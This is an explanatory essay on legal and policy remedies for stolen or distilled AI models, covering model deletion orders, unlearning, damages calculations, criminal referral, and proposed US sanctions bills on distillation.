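The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies destroy models in privacy cases. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the diet company WW had to delete models built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' consent. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that private plaintiffs have asked for it too, including the New York Times in its copyright suit against OpenAI.

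These precedents show that the order is workable, but they give it limited legal support. The FTC was protecting consumers, and the companies had agreed to the terms, so no judge had to decide whether destruction was proportionate. The EU directive is closer to the firm's case because it lets courts order the destruction of electronic files that contain or embody the secret. The rival would reply that its own training accounts for most of the model. Destruction would be easy to justify if the rival had added only a little training to the firm's weights, but if it had spent five times as much as the firm, a judge might prefer to make it pay, especially if hospitals now depended on the app.

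A defendant may instead offer "machine unlearning", which alters a model to reduce the influence of particular data. This suits a dispute over stolen training texts better than one over stolen weights. Every later version of the defendant's model started from the stolen weights, so there is no separate part to remove.

Even with stolen texts, it is hard to verify that removal from a model has worked. The model may stop reciting a text and still give better answers because it was trained on it. As with Kimi K3, only retraining without the disputed material would settle the question, and the defendant wanted to avoid that expense. Quinn Emanuel cites research in which auditors could still find traces of the removed data. Incomplete removal can also help someone work out what was removed. An examiner who finds no trace may have asked the wrong questions, and a defendant who knows the questions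 can train the model to pass.

### How much money

Courts can measure the firm's claim in several ways. Suppose in one year the rival sells its app to 40 hospitals for $50,000 each and spends $1.2 million serving them. Three of the hospitals left the vendor, and two of those three would otherwise have stayed. For each of those two, the firm would have received $100,000 and spent $10,000. Training a comparable model would have cost the rival $5 million. The two companies would have agreed on a royalty of 8% of sales. The vendor's contract sets a payment of $1 million for any unauthorised transfer.

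| Measure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable royalty | 8% × $2,000,000 | $160,000 |
| Owner's loss | 2 × ($100,000 − $10,000) | $180,000 |
| Rival's profit | $2,000,000 − $1,200,000 | $800,000 |
| Agreed damages, from the vendor only | set in the contract | $1,000,000 |
| Rival's saved training cost | | $5,000,000 |

US law lets the firm recover its loss as well as the rival's gain, as long as it doesn't count the same money twice. The rival earned $20,000 profit per hospital, so the firm should leave out the $40,000 from the two it lost:

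$180,000 + $800,000 − $40,000 = $940,000

Whether the owner can claim the training costs that the defendant saved matters much more. In *Epic Systems v. Tata* (2020), a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a $140 million award based on development work that the defendant had avoided. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the federal appeals court in New York threw out an award of about $285 million, partly because the secret was still valuable to its owner and an injunction had stopped further use. A public leak could help an owner claim these costs because it destroys the secret's value.

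If misappropriation was wilful and malicious, a US court can award additional damages of up to twice the original amount. If the firm recovered its loss and the saved training cost, its $5.18 million could become $15.54 million, about 97 times the royalty. Quinn Emanuel suggests checking the logs for evidence of intent, such as the use of a personal device to avoid monitoring. It also warns that an employer cannot recover enhanced damages or legal fees if its agreement with the employee omitted a required notice about whistleblowers.

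China allows punitive damages of one to five times the basic amount in serious, malicious trade secret cases. Damages under the EU directive are meant to compensate the owner. Courts consider the owner's lost profits and the taker's unfair profits, or award at least the royalty the taker should have paid.

If a contract sets the damages in advance, the firm doesn't have to calculate its loss, but US and UK courts may refuse to enforce a sum that is really a penalty, and Chinese courts can reduce one that is far above the loss. The contract with the vendor may also cap the vendor's liability at, say, a year's fees, so the firm should check whether that cap applies to breaches of confidentiality.

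### Criminal referral

An owner can report the theft to the police or, in the US, the FBI. Investigators can get search warrants, follow payments and ask other countries for help. An individual convicted of trade secret theft in the US faces up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. In the UK, prosecutors would generally have to use fraud or computer misuse laws, because ordinary theft law does not treat confidential information as property.

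An owner who seeks a criminal prosecution gives up control. Prosecutors decide whether to charge anyone, and a civil judge may pause the owner's own lawsuit until the criminal case ends. Prosecution is also better suited to a copied model file than to a breach of licence terms, which is usually a matter for the civil courts.

### Sanctions and export restrictions

Companies in China can ignore many of these remedies, which is partly why US politicians turned to sanctions. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill on 22 April 2026, and the White House issued a memorandum on foreign distillation the next day.

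The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, calls distillation without permission a "model extraction attack". As introduced, it covers anyone who uses a closed American model to build or improve another model and who either gets around access controls, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume, coordination and timing of the queries. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and agencies would vote on whether to add newly identified ones to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US technology. The president could also freeze the attackers' property in the US.

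A Senate bill from August, the BLADE Act, would similarly expose foreign distillers and authorise export controls and financial sanctions, according to Senator Bill Hagerty's office (*Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). A milder House bill would have the standards agency NIST help companies defend themselves against distillation attacks (CyberScoop, *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). None of the three bills appears to have become law. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging the government to pass the first (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

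The president may not need a new law to act against distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the US think tank IAPS, recommends considering the Entity List and the 2022 Protecting American Intellectual Property Act for use against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. But that Act punishes significant theft of trade secrets, so the government would have to treat distillation as theft, which no court had clearly done. The Entity List avoids this problem because its listings are based on national security and foreign policy.

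The administration has hesitated to use the export blacklist. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a government panel had approved listing DeepSeek and many others, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. As of October, Zhou had found no listing over distillation. In November the Commerce Department listed a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, but for suspected diversion of AI chips to China, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

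The most important rule in force also concerns chips. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the aim is to stop companies from using remote access to avoid existing chip restrictions. The rule applies whether or not a company has distilled a model.

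Losing access to overseas computing may hurt the accused companies more than a distillation list would. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing. That would slow a competitor, but it wouldn't compensate Anthropic or OpenAI or remove their outputs from an existing model.

China has rejected the accusations. In July its commerce ministry called the threatened sanctions "typical acts of AI hegemony", according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). In September China said that American companies distil models too, including Chinese ones, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the US acted against Chinese companies on this pretext, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI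 firms* (2026). China also offered to discuss the matter in planned government talks on AI.

### Objections to state action

*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports action against large-scale distillation but calls for changes so that the bill doesn't discourage legitimate research. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮* (Sun Media, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out the main objections to the bill.

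One criticism is that the bill relies on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. This seems right. Under the bill's third test, a foreign customer that uses its real name and pays its bills could still be an "attacker" if it trains a model against the provider's terms. The customer doesn't have to be Chinese. The bill defines an "entity of concern" to include any foreign person or entity that carries out such an attack, so a university laboratory in France might qualify. The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, which would still cover most of the conduct that Anthropic and OpenAI described.

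They also think the evidence required for the public list is too thin and may come mainly from the AI companies, so they want a public summary for each accusation. The bill makes this difficult, because officials can't publish an owner's confidential information without the owner's permission. A competitor could therefore supply the evidence against a company on the list and keep that evidence secret. An independent reviewer with access to the logs could check the accusation without revealing detection methods to distillers.

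IAPS, which favours sanctions, has asked the White House to specify which legal powers it intends to use. Companies would then at least know what conduct to avoid.

### Public files, foreign defendants and licensees

Once thousands of people have a file, no court order can get it back. An injunction binds only the people in the case and those who knowingly act with them, so the owner would need to pursue each user separately. The owner should concentrate on identifiable companies that took the file early, knowing where it came from, and ask the court to order them to stop using it or pay a royalty. The leaker can rarely pay for the whole loss. If the leaker was a customer's employee, a contract claim against the customer is probably worth more than a claim against the employee.

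Against a defendant abroad, the owner should first find out what assets or operations the defendant has in countries whose courts are likely to help. US trade secret law covers foreign conduct if an act that furthered it took place in the US, and in *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024) an appeals court let the owner recover profits from sales around the world. But a US court can't send officers into an office in Beijing, and a Chinese court may refuse to enforce its judgment. By suing in China, the owner can get orders that bind the company there. US customs can stop physical goods made with stolen secrets, but not a downloaded model, because an appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the International Trade Commission's power covers only material things. Criminal charges are also hard to enforce against people abroad, though they may stop an executive from travelling. Sanctions can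 cut off the defendant's access to chips and banking without its cooperation, but the government decides when to lift them and may do so in exchange for something unrelated to the owner.

A licensee that wants to keep its contract is much easier to deal with, because it needs updates, support and perhaps the next model. In return, the owner can ask for back payment, a public credit, an audit every six months and a signed statement that the licensee has deleted the extra copies. A court might take two years and award less. The owner would still have to trust a company that has already broken an agreement, so it should put a separate mark in the next copy it delivers.
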